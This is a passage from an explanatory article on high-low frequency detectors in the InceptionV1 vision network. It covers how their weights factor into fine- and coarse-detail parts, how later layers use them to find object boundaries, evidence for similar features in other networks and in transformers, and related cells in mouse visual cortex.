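The formula also explains why uniform texture should have little effect. If the detail is equally fine everywhere, H(p) − L(p) is the same at every position, so the positive and negative weights largely cancel. They cancel completely if the nine weights add up to zero, but the published analysis does not report their sum.

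Some inputs do not fit this account perfectly. Unit 181 in conv2d2 responds to a contrast between textures and has its own direction, so it could be a direct precursor of the detectors. If it were, its weights to mixed3a 70 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the window. Instead, they resemble those of the HF-factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. Schubert and colleagues suggest that unit 181 may respond more to high frequencies, so that the detector uses it to measure fine detail and makes little use of its direction. This is plausible, but they published the weights for only one such pair of units.

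The HF-factor and some of its units, including conv2d2 123, have a slight colour preference, which may explain the greens and magentas in the generated images. Even a small preference can affect feature visualisation because any increase in the response counts. If this explanation is right, a smooth bright green area should slightly excite a detector when it is on the fine side and inhibit it when it is on the coarse side. This effect should be far weaker than that of texture, but no one seems to have measured it.

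### What reading the weights can miss

There are no direct weights between conv2d2 and the detectors. In this part of mixed3a, the signals first pass through a bottleneck, a layer with windows one position wide that reduces the number of units. In the design that Szegedy and colleagues published, it reduces 192 units to 96. Schubert and colleagues multiplied the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it:

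W(p, i) = sum over all bottleneck units k of B(p, k) × A(k, i)

The network's bottleneck has the same form as a factorisation into a spatial and a channel part. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be one reason why the two factors are so clear. However, the bottleneck alone cannot explain why two factors are enough, because its 96 units could carry up to 96. They also found similar factors in networks that lack this bottleneck.

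Multiplying the weights also ignores a ReLU in the bottleneck. Suppose a bottleneck unit computes max(0, F − C), where F is fine detail and C is coarse detail, and a detector gives it a weight of 4. With F = 2 and C = 5, the multiplied weights predict an inhibitory input of 4 × (2 − 5) = −12, but the ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so the detector receives nothing from this unit. The inhibition could still come from another bottleneck unit, so the general pattern may be right even if some individual predictions fail. In *Bilinear Decomposition*, Oramas and Sharkey regard such nonlinearities as the main obstacle to understanding networks from their weights.

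The analysis of conv2d1 is less direct, because its path to the detectors also crosses the ReLU and the pooling step after conv2d2. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains how the Circuits group calculates such "expanded weights". The group takes gradients through the network and either ignores each nonlinear step or replaces it with the closest linear one. Schubert and colleagues accept that this is not a good approximation of the network's behaviour, but use it to estimate how a detector would change if a unit in between were active.

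The method would fail if extended all the way to the pixels, because without ReLUs the whole network would reduce to a single linear filter, which cannot compute a frequency difference. In the 16-pixel example, the absolute value of d would become d + (−d) = 0, so the measure of fine detail would vanish. The method gives sensible results for conv2d1 because the units there have already rectified their inputs. Voss and colleagues describe a similar cancellation in a later layer, and suggest calculating gradients for many example images as one remedy.

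The small weights also remain unexplained. Schubert and colleagues concentrate on the strongest weights and do not report how much of the total the two factors reproduce. Voss and colleagues say such analyses leave a long tail of small weights, and they do not know how much it matters. Some of these weights may have no useful function. Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of neural networks, discusses "interference weights", which arise when a layer packs several features into shared units. These connections are real, but they may reflect that packing more than a calculation the network needs.

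Some units in the two factors may also respond to several kinds of pattern. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to split some of the network's early units into features that are easier to interpret. Researchers could repeat the factorisation with such features in place of conv2d2 units. If the HF-factor and LF-factor became cleaner, mixed units probably caused some of the remaining weights.

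Newer methods set stricter conditions for dividing a network's weights into parts. The components that Goodfire describes must add up to the network's actual weights, and removing those unnecessary for a given input must leave the output nearly unchanged. A comparable test for high-low frequency detectors would replace their weights with the two-factor approximation and measure how much their responses to photographs change.

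### What a hand-built version would add

A stricter test is to build the detectors without copying any trained weights, as the Circuits group did for curve detectors in *Curve Circuits*. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes how the group recreated hundreds of units over five layers, using a small Python program to fill in the weights. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the same test could be adapted to high-low frequency detectors, but no one seems to have published such a test.

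Such a network could be fairly simple. Its first layer would contain pairs of opposite filters for fine and broad stripes at several angles. After a ReLU, the next layers would add the responses over all angles to obtain H and L. The last layer would need only two weight patterns, the Sobel filter X from the table above and the same filter turned by 90 degrees, Y. For a detector at angle θ, the weights would be

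S(p) = cos θ × X(p) + sin θ × Y(p)

At 24 degrees, for example, this gives 0.91 × X + 0.41 × Y. Fifteen angles would produce the whole family.

The formula also predicts the width of the tuning curve. If fineness changes smoothly in direction α with strength g, the response is roughly max(0, g × cos(α − θ) + b). The detector then responds to directions within 90 degrees of its preferred one if b is zero, and within 60 degrees if b is −g ÷ 2. Comparing these curves with the natural ones would show whether a simple threshold accounts for how selective the fifteen units are.

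If the hand-built units closely matched the originals, that would show that the two factors and their arrangement are enough to produce the behaviour without the many small weights. Any patterns on which the responses differed would show where the simple account is incomplete. A match on artificial stripes alone would be weak evidence, since a different circuit might respond to them in the same way, so the comparison should also include photographs and patterns with controlled brightness and contrast.

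Researchers could learn much of this more easily by editing the trained network. Olah reports that removing a unit that detects animals with their heads turned to the right made the network misclassify those animals. Swapping the spatial weights of the HF-factor and the LF-factor in a high-low frequency detector should reverse the detector's polarity, and rotating both sets of weights by 90 degrees should rotate its preferred angle by the same amount.

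## What does the network use the signal for?

Schubert and colleagues followed the weights of the high-low frequency detectors into the next layer, mixed3b. They concluded that the network uses the detectors mainly to find object boundaries and, to a lesser extent, to recognise shapes and textures.

### Why a change in frequency suggests a boundary

A lens brings only one distance into sharp focus. It spreads a point at any other distance into a disc, whose width on the camera's sensor is

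disc width = A × f × |d − s| ÷ [d × (s − f)]

Here A is the width of the lens opening, f the focal length, s the distance in focus and d the distance of the point. For example, a 50-millimetre lens with a 25-millimetre opening might focus on a bird 1 metre away, with a hedge 5 metres from the camera. Each point of the hedge becomes a disc about 1.05 millimetres wide. If a sensor 36 millimetres wide corresponds to 224 pixels in the final image, the disc covers about 6.5 pixels. Stripes in the hedge that repeat every 4 pixels then keep only about 13 per cent of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep about 97 per cent, so fine detail stops at the bird's outline.

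Blur doesn't help distinguish two objects at nearly the same distance. A twig 5 centimetres behind the bird produces blur discs less than half a pixel wide, so it looks as sharp as the bird. But different surfaces usually have different textures, and feathers are finer than bark, so the frequency can change at an outline even when everything is in focus.

This cue is especially valuable when colour and brightness don't reveal a boundary. If someone in a white woollen jumper stands in front of a white plaster wall, colour and average brightness may be the same on both sides of the outline, but the knit stops there. *Explicit Visual Prompting for Low-Level Structure Segmentations* (2023) offers some indirect support. It gave a network additional information from either the high or the low frequencies of each image. The high frequencies helped much more with finding camouflaged objects, while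 the low frequencies were better for finding out-of-focus regions. However, this does not show that the network compared the two sides of a border.

The cue can also mislead. In a close-up of a dog with the focus on its nose, the sharp muzzle may stand out against the dog's own blurred chest. A network that relied on frequency alone would wrongly place an object boundary between them. Olah and colleagues accordingly describe the detectors as one of several rules of thumb for finding boundaries, especially when the background is out of focus.

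### The strongest connections

To see where the signal goes, Schubert and colleagues ranked the 480 units of mixed3b by the L2 norm of their weights from the detectors:

strength = √(sum of weight² over all the detectors and window positions)

For instance, weights of 3 and −4 give a strength of 5. Squaring makes inhibition count as much as excitation, so the detectors could strongly excite or inhibit a high-ranking unit.

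Eight of the top 20 units help detect some kind of boundary, but the researchers do not say how common boundary detectors are in the whole layer. If they made up a tenth of the layer, about two would appear among 20 randomly chosen units, so eight would be far more than chance predicts. If they made up a third, chance would produce about seven. The ranking may also favour units with wide windows, because a 5 by 5 window has 25 weights from each detector and a 3 by 3 window has only nine.

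### A detector for vertical boundaries

Schubert and colleagues look most closely at unit 345 in mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries. Four kinds of earlier unit excite it: high-low frequency detectors, edge detectors, colour contrast detectors and detectors for the ends of lines. Line endings are useful because an object often hides part of a pattern behind it. When a person stands in front of a striped wall, for example, the stripes stop at the person's outline.

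Unit 345 has positive weights from the high-low frequency detectors that respond to a change across a vertical border, whether the fine detail is on the left or the right. These weights form a vertical line in the unit's window, so a change in frequency at several points along the line excites the unit more than a change at a single point.

A toy version of the unit shows how it can combine the cues:

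output = max(0, frequency change + brightness edge + colour contrast + line endings − 4)

A frequency change of 6 with no other cue, as with the white jumper, gives an output of 2. A faint shadow on a wall might produce a brightness edge of 3, which is too weak to excite the unit by itself. Two cues of 3 at the same place would also give an output of 2, so the unit can respond to one strong cue or to several weak ones that coincide.

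### Why ignore polarity?

When a hummingbird is in front of a blurred background, the fine detail is to the right of the bird's left edge and to the left of its right edge. The two edges therefore excite high-low frequency detectors of opposite polarity. A unit that received input from only one of these detectors would miss half of the bird's outline.

Adding the two detectors solves this problem. Let D be the amount of fine detail on the left minus the amount on the right. If the detectors' constants are zero, one computes max(0, D) and the other max(0, −D). With equal positive weights, their sum is |D|, which shows that there is a change but not its direction. If D is 5 at one outline and −5 at the other, the sum is 5 at both. Earlier layers add opposite filters in the same way, to respond to an edge whichever side is dark. With weights of opposite sign, the network would instead recover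 D, including the direction.

Schubert and colleagues support this account with the weights of four object boundary detectors (units 345, 376, 368 and 151). When they grouped the high-low frequency detectors by the angle of the border, regardless of polarity, the weights within each group were very similar. They say only that later units often seem to ignore polarity.

Olah and colleagues call this kind of design "unioning over cases". Their main example is a circuit that detects dogs' heads. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately, then combines them in units that respond to both. The left and right pathways also inhibit each other. Schubert and colleagues do not report such inhibition between high-low frequency detectors of opposite polarity.

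The sum no longer shows which side was sharp, and therefore which side is more likely to be the object in focus. Other units could still pass this information on, since the detectors keep their separate responses in mixed3a. One could test unit 345 directly by showing it a two-sided pattern and its mirror image. Its responses to the two should be nearly equal, while those of a high-low frequency detector should differ.

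### How inhibition helps to find continuous surfaces

Unit 314 in mixed3b is a double boundary detector. High-low frequency detectors excite it where the pattern it detects has a boundary at a particular angle, and inhibit it where the pattern has an unbroken surface. Like unit 345, it responds to the angle of the border regardless of polarity.

For example, a toy unit might detect a vertical strip by looking for a boundary on the left and another on the right, with none in between. Its weights for frequency changes at the three places could be +1, −2 and +1:

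| Frequency changes at left, middle and right | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 4 (a strip with a continuous surface) | 4 − 0 + 4 | 8 |
| 4, 4, 4 (several narrow strips) | 4 − 8 + 4 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 (a plain wall) | 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |

The unit responds most when the middle detector is inactive, so inhibition helps it distinguish one wide object from a row of narrow ones, even though both have boundaries at the left and right. But an inactive middle detector is weak evidence of a continuous surface. It would also be inactive at the boundary where one smooth apple overlaps another, because the frequency does not change there. Edge and colour inputs would have to detect that boundary instead.

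### Other uses

The detectors also contribute to units for bumps and divots (small outward and inward bends in an outline) and to units for shapes resembling lines and curves. Unit 365 in mixed3b, for instance, detects an hourglass shape. Most of these uses are closely related to boundaries, since outlines largely define shapes.

Some units that use the signal have less to do with outlines. Schubert and colleagues mention at least one unit each for patterns, textures and centre-surround arrangements, in which the middle of a patch differs from the area around it. Their centre-surround example, unit 276, responds to texture and also depends heavily on earlier centre-surround and texture units. A unit could use polarity to detect a fine texture surrounded by a smooth area, by combining detectors in a ring, all with their fine side facing inwards. If it ignored polarity, it would respond just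 as well to a smooth spot surrounded by fine texture. Schubert and colleagues do not say in their published analysis whether unit 276 distinguishes the two.

Schubert and colleagues add that the signal helps later layers, from mixed4a onwards, detect more complex shapes, but they do not trace these longer routes in detail.

### From possible influence to actual influence

Large weights show that the detectors can influence boundary units, but not how much they do on real photographs. *Curve Detectors* describes a better measure, which multiplies each mixed3a unit's response to an image by its weight. An input with a weight of 10 and a response of 0.1 contributes 1, while one with a weight of 2 and a response of 5 contributes 10. Since high-low frequency detectors respond only along certain borders, their large weights may have no effect over most of an image. Schubert and colleagues do not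 report these contributions for unit 345.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested whether the size of the weights shows which connections a unit needs. They chose 60 units in each of several networks, including an Inception network, and deleted different proportions of the connections leading to each unit. They then compared the unit's responses to 2,000 photographs before and after. Keeping the connections with the largest weights preserved the responses less well than keeping those with the highest scores on measures that also use gradients. One of these measures, ActGrad, is

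score = average over positions of |a × gradient of the unit's response with respect to a|

where a is the signal that the connection passes on. For a connection straight into the unit, this amounts to the average size of response times weight. However, Hamblin and colleagues deleted connections in all earlier layers at once, and the weight of a distant connection shows nothing about the route from there to the unit. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against a ranking of direct connections like the one for mixed3b.

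Even a large contribution can be unnecessary if other cues do the same job. An ablation tests this by removing a unit's output and measuring what changes. The toy version of unit 345 shows why the choice of images matters:

| Border | Frequency | Brightness | Colour | Normal output | Output without frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White jumper, white wall | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Green apple, red apple | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
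| Hummingbird, blurred background | 6 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The hummingbird's boundary is still detectable without the frequency signal, but the jumper's is not. An average over many photographs could hide this difference if most of them resemble the hummingbird photograph.

No one seems to have published an ablation of the high-low frequency detectors, so their effect on boundary units and the network's accuracy is unknown. The closest experiment removed training images instead of units. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* reports that retraining a ResNet-18 without the 10,000 images most important for the high-low concept did not change how well probes could detect the concept. This suggests that the network can learn the concept from many different images, but the experiment did not test whether the network uses it.

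In the same paper, probes trained to distinguish images with strong high-low contrasts from images that excite boundary and curve detectors were right about 75 to 90 per cent of the time. The network thus seems to retain some of the difference between a change in frequency and a boundary in general. But the test set had only 20 images, so each image accounted for 5 percentage points of accuracy. A probe can also find information that the network never uses.

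Researchers have the tools for a proper ablation. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) extracts circuits that causally affect a network's output. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) traced circuits in later layers of InceptionV1 by removing a feature's activity and finding what changed most in the next layer. The same method would need few changes to work between mixed3a and mixed3b.

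Removing one detector would probably reveal little. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy, although it can seriously reduce accuracy on particular categories. For instance, removing a unit sensitive to waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Removing the five most informative units for a category lowered its accuracy by about 28 per cent, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent. These units were chosen for their importance to one category, so the figures don't predict the effect of removing high-low frequency detectors. They still show that an ablation should remove all fifteen detectors together and report the results by category.

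A test that removes the detectors should also measure the boundary units directly, because later layers might compensate for the loss. Removing fifteen other mixed3a units with similar activity would provide a baseline. If the account of unit 345 is right, removing the detectors should weaken that unit's response most at borders like the jumper's, and hardly at all at borders marked only by colour.

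Anyone who runs this test should first check their copy of the network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that Lucent, a widely used software library, had introduced small differences into one of InceptionV1's normalisation steps, which significantly changed the network's behaviour.

### Is boundary detection the detectors' "goal"?

The Circuits group suggested in 2020 that boundary detectors seem to be the "goal" of high-low frequency detectors. They reasoned that training creates a feature only if later features can use it. The weights of a finished network are limited evidence for this hypothesis about why the detectors formed, because a unit might first become useful for recognising textures and only later develop strong connections to boundary detectors.

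Training aims only at correct category scores. That can still produce features that help to find boundaries, and *High-for-Low and Low-for-High* (2015) bases a boundary detection system on features from VGG, a network optimised to classify objects. But a category score depends on many later units at once. Roughly, the gradient that adjusts a high-low frequency detector is

gradient at the detector = sum over active mixed3b units of (gradient at the unit × weight from the detector)

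Some terms in this sum come from boundary units, and others come from units for texture or shape. Researchers could save copies of the network throughout training and calculate how much each group contributes while the detectors are forming. If the detectors form mainly because they help detect boundaries, the boundary units' share should be large from early on. A share that is large only at the end would suggest that the network started using the detectors for boundaries later.

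Changing the training images would be a stronger test. Computer graphics could produce two sets of images with equally many changes in frequency, one where the changes coincide with the outlines of objects and one where they occur only within objects. If high-low frequency detectors form because they help the network detect boundaries, networks trained on the first set should develop many more of them. Similar numbers in both groups of networks would count against the hypothesis. The comparison might also be informative about animals, since *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes mouse cells whose receptive fields also have two parts.

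## Do other networks learn the same detectors?

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," which would mean that InceptionV1 is not a special case. This universality hypothesis was the last of their three claims about neural networks. They called all three speculative and compared them to the three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of those survive in modern biology, but the third turned out to be badly wrong.

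The hypothesis does not specify how many networks must share a feature, so one network without high-low frequency detectors would not refute it. It would be much less plausible if many networks of similar accuracy, trained on similar photographs, lacked the detectors or built them differently. Two detectors can also seem to match when they detect different things. For example, a fur texture detector and a dog body detector respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues therefore wanted proof that the same features form in many models, and that similar weights connect them across several layers. Their own evidence, which they described as anecdotal, included high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, a variant of the 50-layer ResNet.

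If the hypothesis is true in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it for every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models individually and hope that those models stop changing every year.

### The networks compared in 2021

Schubert and colleagues extended the comparison a year later. They give a layer's depth as its index divided by the total number of layers:

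| Network | Where they found the detectors | Depth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33 per cent | individual units, HF-factor and LF-factor |
| AlexNet | second convolutional layer | 29 per cent | individual units, both factors |
| ResNetV2-50 | start of the second block | 29 per cent | individual units, both factors |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33 per cent | individual units |
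| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | not given | both factors |
| AlexNet trained on Places | not given | not given | three candidate units |

According to Schubert and colleagues, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 each have a family of detectors that covers all 360 degrees, although the exact angles vary. The three candidate detectors in the network trained on Places cover only three of the four main directions. Places is a collection of photographs labelled by scene, such as "kitchen", instead of by object.

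The similarity in depth is weak evidence because AlexNet has so few layers. Its 29 per cent corresponds to two layers out of seven, and the nearest alternatives are 14 and 43 per cent. The size of the receptive field may matter more than depth. AlexNet's first layer has windows 11 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time. It is followed by a pooling step with windows of 3 and a stride of 2, then by the second layer, with windows of 5. A unit in the second layer therefore has a receptive field 1 + 10 + 8 + 32 = 51 pixels wide, close to the 43 pixels of a detector in mixed3a. Perhaps the detectors form in the first layer where receptive fields cover enough of both sides of a border.

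The best part of this evidence comes from the detectors' weights. Schubert and colleagues applied the same matrix factorisation as before to those weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and in each network they found one factor for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, with nearly opposite spatial weights. This partly meets the standard that Olah and colleagues set, because it compares how the networks build the feature as well as what the finished units respond to. But it covers only one step between layers. A fuller comparison would also include the boundary detectors that use the signal.

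### Resemblance is a weak test

Schubert and colleagues matched each detector with the most similar one in InceptionV1, but they report no similarity scores and no tuning curves for the other networks. They also do not say how many networks they searched or whether any lacked the detectors. The 2020 and 2021 comparisons together cover five networks besides InceptionV1, if the two versions of AlexNet count as one. VGG19 appears only in the 2020 comparison. Even if the researchers had picked these five at random, finding the detectors in all five would be compatible with only 55 per cent of networks having them, since 0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05.

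Entezari and Bair's independent search is further evidence that AlexNet learns these detectors. They found 36 units, which make up 14 per cent of its second layer, while the fifteen detectors make up 6 per cent of mixed3a. Both groups found a whole family of detectors, but they judged by eye and used different definitions, so the difference in rates means little.

All these networks are convolutional and learned to label photographs. Places has different labels from ImageNet, but its photographs probably also contain sharp objects, blurred backgrounds and smooth walls. The networks might therefore have learned the same detectors because their photographs share these features. Schubert and colleagues accept that the detectors might not form in a network trained on suitably artificial images, but they expect them to form with most practical datasets.

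Other evidence from early layers is less favourable to universality. Cadena and colleagues found hardly any units in ResNet-50 that respond to a texture wherever its lines fall. They concluded that ResNet-50 learns quite different early features from VGG-19, even though both were trained on ImageNet and classify about equally well.

This could be compatible with the clear HF-factor in ResNetV2-50, even though a high-low frequency detector needs a measure of fine detail that ignores the exact position of the lines. Several units can provide that measure together, as the pairs of opposite filters in InceptionV1's first layer do. The detectors could therefore be universal even if the units that supply their input are not.

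*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) introduced a stricter way to match units. The method compares the response maps of units in an image-generating network with those of units in other networks, over 1,600 generated images. Two units match only if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours. For example, if an AlexNet unit is a generator unit's third-nearest neighbour, but the generator unit is the AlexNet unit's twelfth-nearest, they do not match. A unit with a match in every network in the comparison counts as common to all of them.

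For high-low frequency detectors, this would replace judgement by eye with a score. It would not fully remove the problem of the fur and the dog, because a high-low frequency detector and a boundary detector respond to many of the same pictures. Adding two-sided test patterns and their mirror images would help separate the two detectors.

Matched units may also be easier to understand than unmatched ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compared the two kinds in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained on pictures with captions. The top images for matched units usually showed one concept, while those for unmatched units showed a mixture. The paper warns that this sample is too small to be evidence by itself. If the pattern is general, though, a comparison of single units would miss any shared feature that one of the networks mixes with other features.

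### Features spread over several units

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature with a combination of units, as with the car signal in InceptionV1's dog detectors. This is possible because, although an n-dimensional space can hold only n directions that are all at right angles to each other, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

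A toy layer with four units shows how this works. There are six ways to choose two units out of four, so the layer can store six features if each one activates a different pair. Feature P activates units 1 and 2, Q activates 1 and 3, and R activates 3 and 4. A later unit can detect P by adding its two units, subtracting the other two and applying a ReLU:

P detected = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄)

The detectors for Q and R work in the same way.

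| Features present | Activity of units 1 to 4 | P detected | Q detected | R detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| P and R | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme fails when P and R occur together, so it works well only if they rarely do. Someone who looked only at unit 1 would see it respond to three unrelated things and might give up on it. None of the six features would appear in a list of single units.

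A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such features. It approximates a layer's activity x as a sum of directions d, each multiplied by a strength f that is zero or positive:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises

(error of the approximation)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

There are more directions than units, but the second term penalises activity, so only a few directions are active at once. In the toy layer, a successful autoencoder would find the six pairs. A larger λ makes the features activate less often and the approximation worse.

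### Could there be more than fifteen?

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied this method to the network's first five layers in 2024. *Curve Detectors* had said that ten units in mixed3b together span all orientations, though it called this account slightly simplified. The autoencoder found more curve features in the gaps between those units. It also split unit 359, which responds to curves at two very different angles, mainly into one feature for each curve and a third for both. With a larger λ, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, so the third was probably an imperfection of the method.

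Unit 376 in mixed3b, which uses the high-low signal, is one of the four object boundary detectors whose weights Schubert and colleagues examined. It prefers fur on one side, and the autoencoder seems to split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one, both at the same angle. A fur boundary has a textured side, so the fur-specific feature may depend on polarity even if the general one ignores it.

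The study covered the part of mixed3a with windows 3 positions wide, which contains the high-low frequency detectors. This part has 128 units, and the autoencoder had eight times as many features, or 1,024. The paper mentions no high-low frequency feature among them, but it concentrates on curves and presents selected examples rather than a systematic survey, so the omission is weak evidence that there are no additional ones.

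Later experiments on all of mixed3b, described in an appendix to the same paper, found that many features are also spread over parts of the layer with different window widths. Even the features most concentrated in the part with windows of width 5 had only about 80 per cent of their positive weight there. If mixed3a is similar, an autoencoder trained on one part of it would miss some features.

The author returned to whole families of features later that year. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a related network on mixed3b. It received the layer's activity for one image and had to predict the activity for 32 rotated and reflected versions. The similarity of features i and j was

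S(i, j) = the highest cosine similarity between i and any rotated or reflected version of j

This grouped the features into families that largely agreed with those the Circuits group had made by hand. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched after half a turn. High-low frequency detectors should behave like the curves, but Gorton mentions them only as earlier work and did not analyse mixed3a. Bozoukov studied mixed4a and later layers, and the published graphs show how colour and animal features divide among the parts of a layer. Neither study reports new high-low frequency features.

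If someone does find extra features, Schubert and colleagues' count of fifteen units will still be correct, but there will be more than fifteen features. One extra feature between each pair of neighbours, for instance, would make thirty, spaced 12 degrees apart on average instead of 24. The method could also split a unit, perhaps into one feature for fur beside blur and another for text beside a plain surface.

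It may be hard to say which of these are separate detectors. Suppose two neighbouring units respond in proportion to cos α and cos(α − 24°), where α is the angle of the pattern. Where both are active, their sum is

cos α + cos(α − 24°) = 2 × cos 12° × cos(α − 12°)

which peaks halfway between them. An autoencoder might list this sum as a sixteenth feature, though the network needs nothing beyond the two units to produce it. Gorton refers to evidence that the curve features form a continuous family. If the same is true here, the count would depend partly on how many directions the researcher gave the autoencoder. It could also vary between runs, since Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, note that simple sparse autoencoders find inconsistent features when researchers train them again.

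### Transformers and networks trained without labels

Fel and colleagues provide the only clear sign of a similar feature in a recent network of a different type. They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large set of unlabeled images. Their autoencoder described each image patch with up to 8 of 32,000 concepts. To make the concepts more stable, they required each concept's direction to be an average of activity that real images produce.

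They then looked at the 100 concepts that contributed most to a linear readout's estimates of how far away each part of a picture was. They altered images in several ways, for example by blurring away shadows or keeping only fine detail, and recorded how each concept's activity changed. The concepts formed three main groups. One depended on perspective lines, another on shadows, and the third responded to abrupt changes in detail or texture. Fel and colleagues compare this third group to the detectors that Schubert and colleagues described.

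This makes it less likely that the feature depends on convolution or on category labels. However, the comparison is based on altered photographs and on how the images that excite the concepts look. Fel and colleagues do not report whether each concept prefers one polarity, whether the group covers all angles, or whether DINOv2 builds the concept by combining a high-frequency and a low-frequency signal. A concept that responded to any texture border would also fit their description.

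The two networks also seem to use these features differently. In InceptionV1, the detectors mainly support boundary detectors, while in DINOv2, the most important concepts for dividing images into objects were a separate group that follows outlines. A change from sharp to blurred could still help with both finding outlines and judging distance, because it often marks both an outline and a jump in distance.

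DINOv2 may also represent polarity differently from InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues found pairs of concepts with nearly opposite directions, such as vertical and horizontal lines. InceptionV1 needs a separate unit for each polarity, but a transformer could represent the two as opposite ends of one direction, and a search for matching features would have to allow for this.

Studies that compare several networks directly have not reported the feature. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one set of 6,144 concepts on DINOv2 and two other transformers, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. The autoencoder had to reconstruct the activity of all three networks from that of one. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in each network. The examples include colours, curves and a contrast between foreground and background, such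 as birds against the sky. The last is the closest to a high-low frequency detector, but it could equally depend on colour, shape or the presence of an animal.

Thasarathan and colleagues used only the final layers, where a simple early feature may be harder to find. Their method also favours shared concepts, because these reduce the error for all three networks at once. Only 23 to 38 per cent of the concepts, depending on the network, had a close counterpart in an autoencoder trained on that network alone.

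The largest comparison supplies the kind of score that the 2021 work lacked. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined 162 networks, of which 99 were convolutional and 51 were transformers. They measured how similar each network found 22,248 pictures of objects and summarised the similarities in 50 dimensions per network. They then paired the dimensions of every two networks one to one and calculated

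universality = average over the other 161 networks of cos²(a dimension, its partner)

After a correction for chance, scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Human raters could interpret nearly all of the most universal dimensions, which mostly grouped pictures by concepts such as animals or food. Differences in architecture, training task and training images did not explain which dimensions were universal.

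Mahner and colleagues report no dimension for frequency contrast, but their method would probably miss one. They compared whole pictures, mainly in the second-to-last layer, and frequency contrast appears somewhere along an outline in almost every picture, so it does little to tell pictures apart. They repeated the analysis at three earlier depths and again found that the more universal dimensions were easier to interpret but less tied to object concepts.

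Researchers still disagree about how far universality extends. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that networks with different architectures, datasets and training tasks learn similar representations, sometimes even at the level of single units. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict strong versions of universality. Under either position, high-low frequency detectors could be common but not inevitable.

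The early layers of a transformer may be the most informative. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-attention, the step where a transformer combines information from different patches, progressively weakens high frequencies. Researchers could show the two-sided patterns from 2021 to each layer of DINOv2 and of a transformer trained with labels, rotate the patterns through 360 degrees, and look for directions whose response has a single peak. The same patterns would work for units and autoencoder features, so the results could be compared with the fifteen detectors in InceptionV1.

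## Do animal brains contain similar cells?

The closest known animal counterparts to high-low frequency detectors are cells in the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Ding and colleagues recorded from cells there and found that many respond best when one part of their receptive field contains a fine texture and the other part contains a particular coarser pattern. Researchers cannot calculate a gradient for a living cell as they can for a unit in a network, so the team first modeled each cell.

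### A model of every cell

The method, called an inception loop, takes two days. On the first day, awake mice with their heads fixed look at 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. Their brain cells contain a protein that glows when calcium rises, which happens when a cell fires, and a microscope records thousands of cells at once. Overnight, the researchers train a network to predict each cell's response to any picture. The network uses the same three convolutional layers for every cell, followed by separate weights for each one. It also corrects for eye movements, pupil size and running.

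A cell responds differently each time it receives the same picture, so no model can predict it perfectly. Ding and colleagues therefore showed 100 of the pictures ten times each, kept them out of the training data, and used them to calculate

normalised correlation = correlation between predicted and recorded responses ÷ highest correlation that the cell's noise allows

For example, a correlation of 0.5 divided by a ceiling of 0.7 gives 0.71. The median over 33,714 cells from 14 mice was also 0.71. Squaring this gives about 0.5, so for a typical cell the model explains roughly half of the variation that a perfect model could explain. Findings that come only from the model therefore need more caution than those the researchers checked in the mice.

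### Varied exciting inputs

The researchers then used the model for feature visualisation. They first searched for the image that most excites a cell in the model. Starting from this best image, they generated 20 varied exciting inputs, images that excite the cell almost as strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. The method, adapted from the one that Cadena and colleagues used on VGG-19, minimises

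average over the 20 images of max(0, 0.85 − response ÷ best response) − λ × (smallest distance between any two images)

An image that produces 80 per cent of the best response gets a penalty of 0.05, and one that produces 90 per cent gets none. The second term favours making the two most similar images less alike. For each cell, the researchers used the largest λ that kept the response to every image above 85 per cent of the best.

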